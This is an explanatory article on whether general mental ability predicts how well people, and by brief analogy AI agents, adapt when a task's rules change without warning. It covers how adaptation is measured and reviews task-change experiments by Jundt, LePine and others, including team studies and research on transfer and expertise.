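# Does intelligence predict how well people, and AI systems, adapt when a task changes without warning?

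## What is being predicted and how it is tested

Suppose insurance clerks have learned which claims to approve and which to send to an investigator. Halfway through a shift, the company changes the rules without telling them, and a supervisor starts sending back decisions that would have been right an hour earlier. Some clerks soon work out what has happened, while others keep applying the old rules until the end of the day. Organizational psychologists want to know whether a mental ability test taken months earlier could have predicted which clerks would adapt. The same question arises for an AI agent when someone changes the website or tools it works with.

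More intelligent people adapt better to an unannounced task change by some measures and worse by others. Much of this disagreement comes from what researchers count as adapting, so the measures need to be explained before the results.

### General mental ability, and what a correlation of .3 means

General mental ability (GMA), also called general intelligence or cognitive ability, is what different cognitive tests measure in common. The idea rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, by Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, reprints his table of correlations. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one; a negative correlation means one thing falls as the other rises.) Students' grades in Classics, French, English, mathematics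 and music all correlated positively with one another and with their skill at telling musical pitches apart. The lowest correlation was .40, between pitch and music, and the highest was .83, between Classics and French. Spearman inferred that a common factor lay behind all of them. Psychologists still argue over how many narrower abilities fall under this factor, but they can estimate it from a person's combined score on a varied set of tests.

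The German psychologist William Stern, who introduced the formula for the intelligence quotient, described intelligence in 1914 as "a general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". Under that definition, intelligence would predict adaptation automatically. Ability tests pose new problems, but they don't usually let someone get used to one set of rules and then change the rules without warning, so it takes experiments to find out whether their scores predict adaptation to that kind of change. Psychologists have built tests that come closer to testing this. In one, Tailorshop, the test-taker runs a simulated garment company for twelve virtual months, and each month's decisions on hiring and prices affect the next month's sales. Scores on tests of this kind correlate about .43 with intelligence across 47 studies, according to a 2015 meta-analysis that Hambrick and colleagues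 cite. But in Tailorshop the rules that link prices to sales stay the same throughout, even as sales rise and fall.

An employer who uses a test cares about its validity, meaning how well the score predicts a later outcome. Researchers usually give validity as a correlation, and .3 is a convenient figure to think with. The statistician William Dunlap worked out in 1994 how to turn such a number into a probability, a method that Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe as easier for a broad audience to interpret. If test scores and job performance both follow the usual bell curve, and r is the correlation between them, then the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people is also the better performer is

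½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = .3 that comes to about 60 percent, where a coin toss would give 50. The same formula gives the chance that someone with an above-average score performs above average. Among 1,000 workers, then, about 300 of the 500 with above-average scores will turn out to be above-average performers, and about 200 will not.

The test is more informative when comparing people with very high and very low scores. With a correlation of .3, roughly two-thirds of the top-scoring fifth would perform above average, compared with one-third of the bottom fifth. Grouping people by score in this way is one of the displays described in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991). The test is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it provides little information about a single applicant. Squaring the correlation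 to say that the test "explains 9 percent of the variance" is not very useful. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* quotes with approval a passage in which the psychologist Arthur Jensen called this habit "uninformative and misleading".

A correlation of .3 between intelligence and ordinary job performance is now a generous estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16. It rose to .22 after the researchers corrected for unreliable measures of performance and, in some of the studies, for the narrowed range of scores in the sample. Earlier estimates, from twentieth-century data, were .31 and, in a much-cited 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter,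 .51. All of these figures concern overall performance, and a test could predict how well clerks do over a year without predicting which of them will struggle when the rules change.

### Adaptive performance

Researchers have no settled definition of adaptation. Baard, Rench and Kozlowski (2014), in *Performance Adaptation*, complain that what researchers mean by it is "often broad, vague, and inconsistent". Researchers disagree mainly about whether adaptability is a quality of the person or of their performance. Robert Ployhart and Paul Bliese, psychologists who approach it through hiring, define it as a blend of a person's abilities, dispositions and motives. Researchers who study training tend to say that someone has adapted if they do well when the task they trained on changes.

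Adaptive performance here means what people do, and how well they do it, when their work changes. Testing whether ability predicts adaptation requires separating this behavior from the stable trait that should predict it. The National Research Council's *Adaptability and Inventiveness* (2015) urges the same separation. If a definition of adaptability includes cognitive ability, some of the correlation between the two is true by construction.

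Most descriptions of adaptive performance in real jobs go back to *Adaptability in the Workplace*, by Pulakos, Arad and colleagues (2000). They analyzed over 1,000 accounts of incidents from 21 jobs and sorted them into eight dimensions: solving problems creatively; dealing with uncertain or unpredictable situations; learning new tasks, technologies and procedures; adapting to other people; adapting to other cultures; adapting physically; handling work stress; and handling emergencies. They then wrote a questionnaire, the Job Adaptability Inventory, and gave it to people in 24 jobs. Answers from 1,619 respondents fell into the same eight groups, and answers from another 1,715 fitted those groups well.

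Two of the eight are close to the clerk's situation. The first, dealing with unpredictable situations, means acting sensibly without full information and changing plans or priorities when circumstances change. The second, learning new tasks, technologies and procedures, means picking up a different way of doing the job. When a company installs new software and runs a training day, its staff mostly need the second. A clerk whose rules have changed without notice needs both, but has to deal with the unpredictable situation first, because nobody starts learning a new procedure before suspecting that the old one has stopped working.

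### A task-change experiment, step by step

Real workplaces rarely change one thing at a time, or for everyone at once, so psychologists study such changes in the laboratory. In a task-change experiment, people learn a task, and the experimenter then alters it while they are working, usually without warning. *Adaptability from a Process Perspective* (Jundt, 2009) describes the procedure in unusual detail.

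The final sample was 283 Michigan State University undergraduates. They first filled in an online questionnaire that asked for their scores on the ACT or SAT, the American college admission tests. In the laboratory they sat at a simulated radar station. For each target that appeared on the screen, they called up information, used it to classify the target's type, class and intent, and decided whether to shoot it down or clear it. Correct decisions earned points. Participants had two minutes to read an online manual before each three-minute trial and two minutes to look at feedback afterwards.

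Participants completed six trials this way, which gave them time to form habits and let the experimenter measure how well each person did at the start (baseline performance) and how fast each improved (skill acquisition). Before the seventh trial, the task changed. The instructions stayed much the same, and nobody mentioned the change. After six more trials, a questionnaire tested whether participants had noticed anything and what they now knew about the task. No group continued with the original version, so the main comparison was with each person's own earlier trials.

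Jundt divides adaptation into detecting that something has changed, diagnosing what changed, and finding a way of working that suits the new conditions. People who are told about a change don't have to detect it. They also avoid the mistake of blaming bad results on their own carelessness and trying harder at a method that no longer works. In Jundt's experiment, participants could find evidence of the change in the manual and feedback screens, which changed along with the task. These also covered changes that a given participant wasn't facing, so participants who read them still had to diagnose which changes applied to them.

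The change differed by group. For some participants, the number of targets rose from 12 to 18. This made the task harder, but what they had learned still applied, and they mainly had to work faster. For others, the familiar information stayed on the screen, but its values fell outside the range the rules covered. That made it useless, so they had to use new information instead. A third group had the same number of targets and the same information as before, but now lost points whenever a target crossed a defensive perimeter, and some targets appeared close to it without warning. These participants could still classify targets as before, but had to learn which ones to deal with first.

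Making a task harder may place different demands on people than changing what the task requires. Jundt expected extra effort to matter most when there were more targets, and reasoning to matter most when priorities shifted. Several well-known training studies had ended with a scenario that was longer, harder and more complex at once. If abler people score higher on such a scenario, we can't tell whether they adapted better or are just better at hard tasks. LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000), in *Adaptability to Changing Task Contexts*, came closer to the clerk's case by changing the rules for making correct decisions in a way that was not obvious to participants.

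### Who adapted better?

After the trials, researchers turn each person's record into a score for adaptation. They have done this in several ways, and the choice matters. In an invented example, two clerks, Ana and Ben, each handle 100 files an hour, and the rules change without warning at the end of the fourth hour. The table shows how many files each gets right.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
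|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 60 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| Ben | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 68 |

The simplest score is the post-change level, which is how well someone performs after the change, regardless of how they did before it. Ana averages 72 correct files in the last four hours and Ben averages 62, so Ana scores higher. LePine and colleagues used a score like this, the accuracy of decisions made after the rules had changed. The post-change level is the right score for a manager who has to staff the afternoon. But it is a flawed measure of adaptation, because Ana was well ahead of Ben before the change, and some of her afternoon lead may have carried over from the morning.

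One remedy is to adjust for earlier performance by comparing each clerk with others who had a similar record. Suppose that, across the whole office, clerks who got 90 files right in the fourth hour went on to average 70, and clerks who got 70 right went on to average 62. Ana is then 2 files above expectation and Ben is exactly on it, so Ana still comes out ahead. But the result now depends on how their colleagues did. If the clerks with 90 had gone on to average 74, Ana would have been 2 below expectation and Ben would have come out ahead.

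Another remedy is to measure transition adaptation, which is how well someone avoids an immediate loss relative to their own earlier performance. When the rules change, Ana falls from 90 to 60 and Ben falls from 70 to 56, so Ben does better on this measure because he loses 14 points and Ana loses 30. This may be the measure to care about for work in which a sudden burst of errors does the damage. However, it favors people who performed poorly before the change, because they had less to lose. A clerk who had never mastered the old rules could hardly get worse when they stopped applying, and would therefore score as highly adaptable.

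After the change, Ana learns faster than Ben, gaining 8 files an hour to Ben's 4. But in the morning Ana was gaining 10 an hour and Ben only 2, so Ana's rate has fallen by 2 and Ben's has risen by 2. This comparison with a person's own earlier rate is called reacquisition adaptation, and Ben does better on it. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, built a statistical model that estimates the sudden loss and the later relearning separately.

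Researchers can also score specific behaviors instead of results. *Team Adaptation and Postchange Performance* (LePine, 2003) measured how 73 teams adapted the structure of their members' roles after an unforeseen change. Jundt recorded whether participants used the new information correctly and prioritized the right targets. In the insurance office, a researcher might time how long each clerk took to open the revised rulebook, perhaps ten minutes for Ben and forty for Ana. These behaviors show how a person adapted, which a count of correct files can't, but the researcher has to know beforehand which behavior is right. Outside the laboratory, where results may be hard to count and the moment of change may be unknown, researchers often rely on supervisors' judgments, as *Predicting Adaptive Performance* (Pulakos et al., 2002) did with 739 military personnel.

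Suppose Ana has the higher GMA score and the rest of the office follows the same pattern. A researcher who analyzes the post-change level will report that ability helps people adapt, while one who analyzes the loss at the moment of change will report, from the same data, that it hinders them.

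## Why higher ability might help or hurt when work changes

In the invented insurance office, Ana's performance fell more than Ben's when the rules changed, but she still did better than him for the rest of the day. Psychologists had reasons to expect both results before they had much data on either. Most of those reasons came from research on other topics, such as hiring, school tests or chess, so applying them to a clerk whose rules have changed without notice takes an extra step of reasoning.

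### Spare capacity

Hunter and Schmidt (1996), in *Intelligence and Job Performance*, call general mental ability the dominant cause of the large differences in how much work people get done. Their explanation includes the flexibility hypothesis. Any job uses up some of a person's capacity to process information. Abler people have more of this capacity, so they have more left over during ordinary work. Noticing a change and working out a new method take spare capacity, so abler people should adapt better.

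The main support for the flexibility hypothesis is that ability tests predict performance better in more complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reported validities of .58 for professional and managerial jobs, .51 for jobs of medium complexity and .23 for unskilled jobs. These older figures are probably too high, but the argument depends on the gap between simple and complex jobs. The flexibility hypothesis explains that gap if new problems keep turning up in complex jobs. But complex jobs also involve more to learn and harder decisions even when nothing changes, which could also explain the gap.

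A rival explanation is that ability predicts performance mainly because abler people learn the job faster, according to the summary of research in *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, a career-advice article by 80,000 Hours. Ability still helps after researchers account for job knowledge, because abler people judge unfamiliar situations better. A rule change can make job knowledge worthless. Ana would then lose any part of her lead that came from knowing the old rules, and only her better judgment could help that afternoon.

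Reder and Schunn, in *Bringing Together the Psychometric and Strategy Worlds*, tested which abilities are linked to adapting well. They had 57 adults land planes in a simulated air traffic control task. Jumbo jets always needed the long runway, while other planes could sometimes use the short one. Keeping the long runway free made sense when there were many jumbo jets, but when there were few, it was easier to land every plane there. As the share of jumbo jets went from 25 percent to 5 percent and then to 50 percent, most participants changed how they used the runways, some much more than others. Participants who were good at inductive reasoning, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, adapted better. Working memory and processing speed did not predict how well participants adapted.

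Working memory and speed are about as close as a test can get to measuring spare capacity, so this result counts against Hunter and Schmidt's mechanism, though not their conclusion. Inductive reasoning is a large part of what general ability tests measure, so people with higher ability may adapt better because they are good at spotting patterns, whether or not they have capacity to spare. However, only the mix of planes changed in this task, while the landing rules stayed the same.

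Adapting may also depend less on general ability than either explanation suggests. In *Individual Differences in Adaptive Processing in Complex Learning and Cognitive Performance*, Snow, Chastain and Jackson (1992) tried to measure adaptability directly in 303 Air Force recruits. In one test, the recruits answered some questions grouped by type and others in a jumbled order, which forced them to keep switching methods. Their adaptation score was how well they did on the jumbled questions compared with what their grouped score predicted. This score correlated only .22 with the military's entrance test, and similar scores from a figure-memory task and a shooting game correlated .13 and .01.

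The three adaptation scores were also only weakly correlated with one another (.32, .12 and .06). The scores were not very reliable, which lowers all of these correlations. But Snow and colleagues also suggest that adapting may be largely specific to the task, in which case no general test could predict it well on every task.

### Transition and maintenance

In *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989), the psychologist Kevin Murphy divides working life into transition stages, when people are learning new tasks or doing unfamiliar ones, and maintenance stages, when they are doing what they already know well. He argues that ability is critical in transition stages and matters less in maintenance stages, whereas Schmidt, Hunter and Alice Outerbridge had proposed in 1986 that it matters about equally at every stage of a job. On Murphy's account,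 an unannounced rule change puts an experienced clerk back into a transition stage, so ability should matter more again.

There is good evidence that ability matters less as people gain experience. Hulin, Henry and Noon reviewed studies of validity over time for the US Air Force and found that common ability measures predict performance less well as time passes and people practice. Phillip Ackerman found a similar shift in the air traffic task, which he helped design. Reasoning ability best predicted performance early in training, perceptual speed later, and simple reaction time by the end. But these studies mostly followed people who kept doing the same task. To test whether ability becomes important again, researchers have to change the task. LePine and colleagues found in 2000 that ability did predict performance better after a change.

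Abler people can lose more when the task changes even if ability becomes a better predictor of performance, because their lead depends on how widely performance varies as well as on the correlation. Suppose that before the change the clerks' hourly scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 files and a correlation of .3 with ability. A clerk one standard deviation above average in ability will then get about .3 × 10 = 3 more files right per hour than a clerk of average ability. After the change, everyone does worse and the scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 6, while the correlation rises to .4. The abler clerk's lead is now .4 × 6 = 2.4 files. Ability predicts performance better, as Murphy expected, but the abler clerk's score has fallen by 0.6 of a file more than the average clerk's.

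### Practice on a similar task

Research on transfer, the effect of practicing one task on how well someone does another, gives one reason to expect abler people to lose more when a task changes. The argument is that less able people gain proportionally more from practice when the new task closely resembles the old one. A task whose rules have just changed is still much like the old one, so less able people should keep more of the benefit of their practice and lose less.

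The evidence for the claim about practice goes back to Arthur Sullivan, in *The Relation Between Intelligence and Transfer*, a doctoral thesis from 1964 that used about 2,500 schoolchildren in Newfoundland and Montreal. Pupils in one group spent 15 to 20 minutes on 24 easy puzzles that illustrated six general principles. A matched group did ordinary classwork. Twenty minutes later both groups took a harder test, and Sullivan worked out how much of the possible improvement the practice had produced:

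transfer (percent) = 100 × (E − C) / (T − C)

Here E is the average score of the pupils who practiced, C is the average of those who did not, and T is the highest possible score. If the test has 40 questions and the two groups average 30 and 20, transfer is 50 percent. Dividing by the room for improvement partly corrects for high scorers having less of it.

Some of the results fit the argument well. When 35 eighth-graders practiced number series and then took a number series test, those with the lowest IQs gained most. When 83 tenth-graders practiced verbal analogies and then took a verbal analogies test, only those with IQs below 100 gained significantly. But when 72 sixth-graders did the same kind of practice and test, the brightest gained most. So for lower-IQ pupils to gain most, it was not enough that the practice closely resembled the test. Pupils also had to be doing well before they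 practiced. Sullivan suggests that the older, brighter pupils had already learned the principles at school, so the practice had little to teach them. If so, their smaller gains don't show that they were bad at carrying over what they had learned.

Coaching may also have helped the less able pupils. Sullivan's practice session included an explanation of every mistake, repeated with new examples until the pupil could solve a similar puzzle. In earlier British research that Sullivan reviews, Stephen Wiseman and Jack Wrigley compared practice with coaching on an intelligence test. Practice raised the scores of the most able children by 21.9 points and those of the least able by 3.9. Coaching raised the scores of the most able by 5.0 points and those of the least able by 8.8. Participants in task-change experiments get no coaching, so they are more like the children who only practiced.

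Goska and Ackerman (1996), in *An Aptitude-Treatment Interaction Approach to Transfer Within Training*, applied Sullivan's approach to 232 college students learning a procedure. They varied how long the students trained and how closely the training resembled the final task, and concluded that the approach "partially generalizes" to this kind of learning.

The other half of the argument, that a task with new rules closely resembles the old one, is more doubtful. The principles change in the insurance office, though the forms and the screen don't, whereas Sullivan's experiments kept the same principles and sometimes changed the material, for example from numbers to letters. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research on transfer, lists nine ways two tasks can be near or far from each other, and attributes much of the disagreement in the field to comparing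 "apples and oranges". A surprise rule change happens in the same room and on the same afternoon as the old task, but it may require quite different knowledge.

If that makes it a case of far transfer, Sullivan's research suggests the opposite. When 74 fifth-graders practiced number series and then took a letter series test, those with IQs above 115 gained the most, and those with IQs below 100 did not gain significantly.

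### Routines that stop working

A stronger argument is that people build up routines closely suited to a task as they get better at it, so the more skilled they are, the more routines a change can make useless. If abler people are more skilled by the time the change comes, the change should hurt them more.

Skilled people can struggle when a task changes. In *Performance =/= Behavior*, Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989) gave factory scheduling problems to three professional schedulers, with six to 20 years of experience, and to six students. Participants assigned jobs to three machines by moving magnetic cards around a metal board. The task differed from the schedulers' real work in a few small ways. On an easy problem where these differences didn't matter, the professionals took about one minute and the students almost four. On a harder one, the professionals averaged 15.5 minutes and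 the students 17.2, which is not a significant difference.

The recordings of what people said and did show why. The most experienced scheduler kept wanting to change the length of a production run, which was normal at the factory but impossible with fixed-size cards. The scheduler also thought two cards stood for two different parts when they stood for a single part, and found it hard to ignore a factory restriction that the researchers had removed. These mistakes come from knowing a slightly different job very well. But the professionals' knowledge still had some value. Two of their three solutions to the hard problem were workable, compared with two of the students' six.

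Like Ana, strong chess players lose more than weak ones when familiar patterns disappear, but they still end up ahead. After looking at a position for a few seconds, they can remember far more of it than weak players can, largely because they recognize familiar groups of pieces. Their advantage shrinks sharply when the pieces are in random places. In 2003, Fernand Gobet and Andrew Waters also chose the pieces themselves at random, and the stronger players still remembered more.

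But neither of these studies measured intelligence. The schedulers differed from the students mainly in having spent years on the job, and the strong chess players had studied far more chess. The finding that experts lose more would extend to intelligent people only if abler people have built up more specialized routines than less able people by the time the task changes. That may not be true in a workplace where everyone has done the job for years, since differences in ability matter less with practice. In the laboratory, everyone has had the same short practice and the abler people have probably learned more from it, but it's less clear that an hour or two is long enough to form habits that get in the way.

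An experiment from 1936 suggests that higher ability can hurt when a task changes. Ryans, whose work Sullivan describes, had people replace letters with numbers according to a code, then changed the code after five minutes. The brighter participants slowed down and made more errors with the new code, while the less able ones got faster and made fewer. This is close to a modern task-change experiment, and it is better evidence for the claim than research on experts.

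Even so, more able people could lose more simply because they had gained more before the change. Suppose the change in the insurance office wiped out half of what each clerk had learned since the first hour. Ana, who had gone from 60 files to 90, would lose 15, and Ben, who had gone from 64 to 70, would lose 3, even though Ana is no less flexible than Ben. To show that ability itself brings a larger loss, researchers would have to compare more and less able people who were doing equally well before the change.

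### Success and overconfidence

More able people may also be slower to notice that the task has changed. They have usually done well, and doing well makes people confident. Confident people put in less effort and pay less attention to signs that something is wrong. They therefore keep using the old method for longer, and their performance drops more.

Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues found some support for this in a 2001 study in which undergraduates played repeated games of Mastermind, where players try to work out a hidden code. Success in one game made players more confident, but when they were more confident than usual, they tended to do worse in the next game. Robert Sternberg argued in 2004 that intelligent people are especially prone to a kind of foolishness that comes from success, because they start to believe they know everything and nothing can go wrong.

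In a 2003 reply to Vancouver and colleagues, Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke cited nine meta-analyses in which more confident people performed better, and experiments in which performance improved after researchers raised people's confidence with false feedback. The experiments are stronger evidence, because the correlations could arise from good performers becoming confident. But the two sides partly measured different things. Vancouver and colleagues compared the same person at more and less confident moments, while much of the research that Bandura and Locke cited compared different people. Confidence could help someone persist with a hard task and still make them a little careless after a good round.

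The larger problem for predicting who adapts is that none of this research compared abler and less able people after an unannounced change. The argument holds only if abler people are overconfident, rather than confident for good reason, and miss evidence that others would notice. But someone who is used to getting 90 files right might be the first to suspect that the rules have changed when the supervisor starts sending files back. Ben, who is used to 30 mistakes an hour, has less reason to be surprised by a few more.

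### Losing more and relearning faster

All three reasons for expecting ability to hurt concern the immediate loss. A clerk's practice may carry over badly to the new rules, and old habits or overconfidence may cause a run of errors. But once the errors make it obvious that the old method no longer works, these arguments give little reason to expect a more able clerk to be slow to learn a new one. Old habits could keep interfering for a while, as they did with the most experienced scheduler, but we would need evidence that they interfere for longer in more able people, which research on experts can't provide.

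The arguments that higher ability helps are more about what happens after the initial loss. If abler people are better at working out rules from examples, they should find the new rules faster. They could then lose more performance at first, as Lang and Bliese later found they did, and still overtake everyone else by the end of the day.

However, abler people who relearn quickly may not score high on reacquisition adaptation, because that score compares each person's rate of relearning with their own earlier rate of learning. In Murphy's account, first learning the job is also a transition stage, so abler people should have learned quickly then too. If ability helps equally both times, they will show no advantage on this measure, even though they are learning the new rules faster than other people.

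## 2000 to 2005: the first rule-change experiments

The management researcher Jeffery LePine and his colleagues ran some of the first modern experiments that changed a task without warning and compared more able people with less able ones. Some participants worked alone and others in teams of three. In every experiment, the more able people or teams did better after the change. It is less clear whether this was because they adapted better.

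### Judging 75 aircraft

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine, Jason Colquitt and Amir Erez had 73 undergraduates work through a three-hour naval simulation. Each participant used nine cues to judge how threatening 75 aircraft were, one at a time, and got feedback on the decisions. The correct answer depended on how much weight each cue carried. The weights changed after the 25th and 50th aircraft, and nobody told the participants.

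As an invented example, suppose people judge a threat from three cues, each scored from 1 (harmless) to 7 (threatening), and the correct threat level is a weighted average of the three. At first, speed counts for 60 percent, and size and closeness for 20 percent each. After the change, closeness counts for 60 percent, and speed and size for 20 percent each. Someone who keeps using the weights they learned at first can then get the threat level wrong.

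| Aircraft | Speed | Size | Closeness | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and distant | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Slow and close | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Fast and close | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who has mastered the old rule now rates the fast, distant aircraft two points too high and the slow, close one two points too low. Becoming more cautious about every aircraft would fix one error and make the other worse. The old rule still gives the right answer for the fast, close aircraft, so a few of those in a row would hide the change. To recover, the participant must work out from scattered errors that closeness now matters more than speed. This takes inductive reasoning, the ability that predicted how well people adapted in Reder and Schunn's air traffic task.

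### Did ability matter more after the change?

LePine and colleagues looked at whether ability made more difference to people's decisions after the rules changed than before. Statisticians call this an interaction. In its simplest form, it is the last term in this equation:

accuracy = a + b × ability + c × after + d × (ability × after)

Here "after" is 0 for decisions made before the change and 1 for decisions after it, and ability is in standard deviations from the average. Before the change, someone one standard deviation above average is b points ahead of an average participant. After the change, the lead is b + d. If b is 2 and d is 3, the lead grows from 2 points to 5. If people with higher ability lost more than others when the rules changed, and never made up the difference, d would be negative.

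Participants with higher ability made better decisions from the start, and the effect of ability became significantly stronger after the changes, as the flexibility hypothesis and Murphy's account of transition stages both predict. The size of the effect is less certain because the sample had only 73 people. A correlation of .3 in a group that size is compatible with a true correlation of about .1 to .5.

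The main objection is that average performance rose after the rule changes, when it should have fallen if the changes had simply made people's knowledge worthless. Participants were probably still improving at parts of the task that the changes didn't affect, such as reading the cues and using feedback. If more intelligent people learn these skills faster, their lead will grow even without a rule change.

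Suppose the rules had stayed the same throughout. A more able participant might get 50, 60 and 70 percent right in the three sets of 25 aircraft, and a less able one 45, 50 and 55 percent, so the lead would grow from 5 points to 15. A researcher who compared the first set with the later ones would find a positive interaction and conclude that ability helps people adapt, even though the rules had not changed.

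A comparison group that kept the original rules would have helped separate adapting from continued learning. Another solution is to estimate how fast each person was learning before the change and see whether their later performance departed from that trend, as Lang and Bliese did in 2009. LePine and colleagues did not control for the rate of learning.

Comparing whole sets of aircraft also hides how participants perform right after the rule changes. An abler participant could do very badly on the 26th to 30th aircraft, work out the new rule, and still outscore the others across the whole set by more than before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about transition adaptation.

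### Teams with a broken link

LePine's team experiments let researchers observe how teams adapted, as well as the effect on their scores. Three people sat at networked computers in the roles of Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. Each knew how to interpret three of an aircraft's nine measurements and recommended a response, from 1 (ignore) to 7 (defend). Alpha then made the final decision. Nobody could directly see all the information they needed. For example, only Bravo could measure how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and only Charlie knew how to interpret that figure, so Bravo sent it to Charlie through a menu.

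Partway through the session, this link stopped working. Bravo could still choose the menu option, but the figure no longer reached Charlie, and the software didn't let the two of them exchange text messages. The most efficient solution was for Bravo to send the figure to Alpha, who then typed it in a message to Charlie. For this to work, Charlie had to tell someone that the figure was missing, Bravo had to send it somewhere new, and Alpha had to take on an extra job. LePine calls this kind of reorganization role structure adaptation.

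A broken communication link is quite different from a rule change, because the team's knowledge of what makes an aircraft threatening is still correct and only its way of passing information around has failed. *Team Adaptation in Context* (2017), a review that pooled studies of team adaptation, warns that such studies have imposed conceptually different kinds of change, such as a novel environment and a downsizing. If ability had an effect in both the individual and the team experiments, that would suggest its effect isn't limited to learning new rules.

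In the 2003 experiment with 73 teams, *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, the link failed abruptly. Members' ability did not explain differences in team performance before the failure, but teams with abler members did better after it. Because this lead appeared only after the change, it is unlikely to be left over from earlier. The measure of role structure adaptation statistically accounted for the relationship between ability and performance after the failure, which fits the idea that abler teams did better because they reorganized. But LePine did not assign teams to reorganize or not, so something else about the better teams could have helped them reorganize and perform well.

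Two years later, LePine's *Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change* reported what happened when the link failed gradually. The participants were 192 college juniors and seniors in 64 teams. The link began to fail on the 44th aircraft, then failed more and more often until it was completely dead after the 63rd. For each of the last 20 aircraft, a team scored 1 if Charlie had received the missing figure in a message from Alpha and 0 if not.

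To measure ability, LePine gave each participant the 50-question Wonderlic Personnel Test and averaged the scores within each three-person team. These team averages had a mean of 23.6 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A team's performance might instead depend on its highest scorer, who could find the solution for everyone, or on its lowest scorer, who could hold everyone up. LePine could not really separate these possibilities, because the team average correlated above .75 with both the highest and the lowest score.

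Many teams never settled on a solution or took a long time to find one. When the link finally died, a typical team had an estimated 28 percent chance of using the new arrangement. Ten aircraft later, about half the teams were using it. Abler teams were more likely to have adapted by the time the link died. In the full analysis, the chance for an otherwise average team was

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = −1.012 + 0.213 × (team's ability score − average)

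The formula gives about 18 percent for a team one standard deviation below average in ability and 38 percent for a team one standard deviation above. LePine reports a smaller difference, 21 percent versus 30 percent. Those figures are close to what the formula gives for teams just one Wonderlic point below and above average (23 and 31 percent), so the article probably understates the effect of ability.

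After the link had failed completely, higher-ability teams did not adapt faster than other teams. This seems to count against the idea that ability mainly helps people relearn, but the teams had already handled 20 aircraft while the link was gradually failing. Teams that learned quickly during that period would have had a head start, so their faster learning would not show in how quickly they improved afterwards.

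A team's accuracy before the failure only weakly predicted whether it reorganized. That accuracy correlated .14 with the number of aircraft for which the team used the new arrangement, compared with .42 for ability. The link between ability and reorganizing therefore wasn't just a result of abler teams having been better at the task from the start. Teams that used the new arrangement for more aircraft also tended to make somewhat more accurate decisions later, with a correlation of .28.

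LePine had already found in a 1998 doctoral dissertation, *An Integrative Model of Team Adaptation*, that more able teams were more likely to adapt. That experiment used 141 teams and included both abrupt and gradual failures. The two later articles probably draw on the same teams, since they cover 73 teams with an abrupt failure and 64 with a gradual one, and the total of 137 is close to the dissertation's 141. If so, the three works are closer to one large experiment than to three separate confirmations.

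Of the two kinds of failure in the dissertation, teams were more likely to adapt to the abrupt loss of the link. A total breakdown is easy to recognize, but when a figure only sometimes fails to arrive, the fault could be temporary. Waiting may be sensible at that stage. LePine points out that teams would have been better off keeping their old arrangement if the disruption had been temporary, and participants couldn't know that it wasn't.

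### Difficult goals

In the 2005 experiment, LePine also gave each team a target for its average score. The easy target was about one standard deviation below what teams in a pilot study had achieved, and the difficult one was about one standard deviation above. Difficult goals usually improve performance on familiar work, but LePine suspected that they could hinder teams after an unexpected change, because people who are watching their score have less attention left for finding a new method.

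Difficult goals neither helped nor hurt adaptation overall. Their effect depended on members' goal orientation, or what they want from a challenging task. People with a strong learning orientation want to understand the task and get better at it. Those with a strong performance orientation want others to think well of their ability, or at least not to think badly of it. A person can be high or low on both, and the two were almost uncorrelated in these teams.

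LePine reports that teams with a strong performance orientation had a 23 percent chance of having adapted by the time the link stopped working if their goal was easy, and a 3 percent chance if it was difficult. These figures appear to describe teams a full point above average on the questionnaire, or about two standard deviations, so few of the 64 teams can have scored that high. The published coefficients imply that difficult goals lowered the chance from about 38 percent to 15 percent for teams one standard deviation above average, and raised it from about 19 percent to 40 percent for teams one standard deviation below.

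After the link failed, teams with difficult goals adapted faster if their members were keen to learn (high in learning orientation), and more slowly if their members had little interest in learning. The direction of these results is more believable than their exact size, because LePine tested 14 such effects, including those of ability, in only 64 teams.

The teams' messages suggest why goals worked this way. Two doctoral students rated the messages for friendliness, discussion of the problem's cause and possible solutions, and attention to the team's score. While the link was failing, teams that discussed causes and solutions were more likely to adapt, and teams that talked about their score were less likely to. After the link had stopped working completely, teams that talked more about their score adapted faster. Talking about the score may have distracted teams that were still trying to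 understand the problem, and later reminded those with no solution that they needed one.

But these conversations don't explain why ability helped. Teams with higher-ability members were not noticeably friendlier, and they did not discuss the problem more during the failure or talk more about their score afterwards. Perhaps they needed fewer messages to find the solution, or made better use of the ones they sent.

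Higher ability also did not protect teams from the effects of difficult goals. LePine had expected higher-ability teams to have enough spare capacity to watch their score and look for a new arrangement at the same time. LePine found no sign of this in the 2005 analysis, and in LePine's dissertation ability appeared to be more closely related to adaptation when goals were easy. If spare capacity explained the benefit of ability, that benefit should have been largest for the teams under the most pressure.

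### Personality as a rival predictor

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine and colleagues also tested two personality traits that might predict who adapts: openness to experience (curiosity and interest in new ideas) and conscientiousness (being organized, careful and hardworking). Neither trait predicted how well the 73 students judged aircraft before the rules changed. After the changes, students who were more open made better decisions, as expected, but those who were more conscientious unexpectedly made worse ones.

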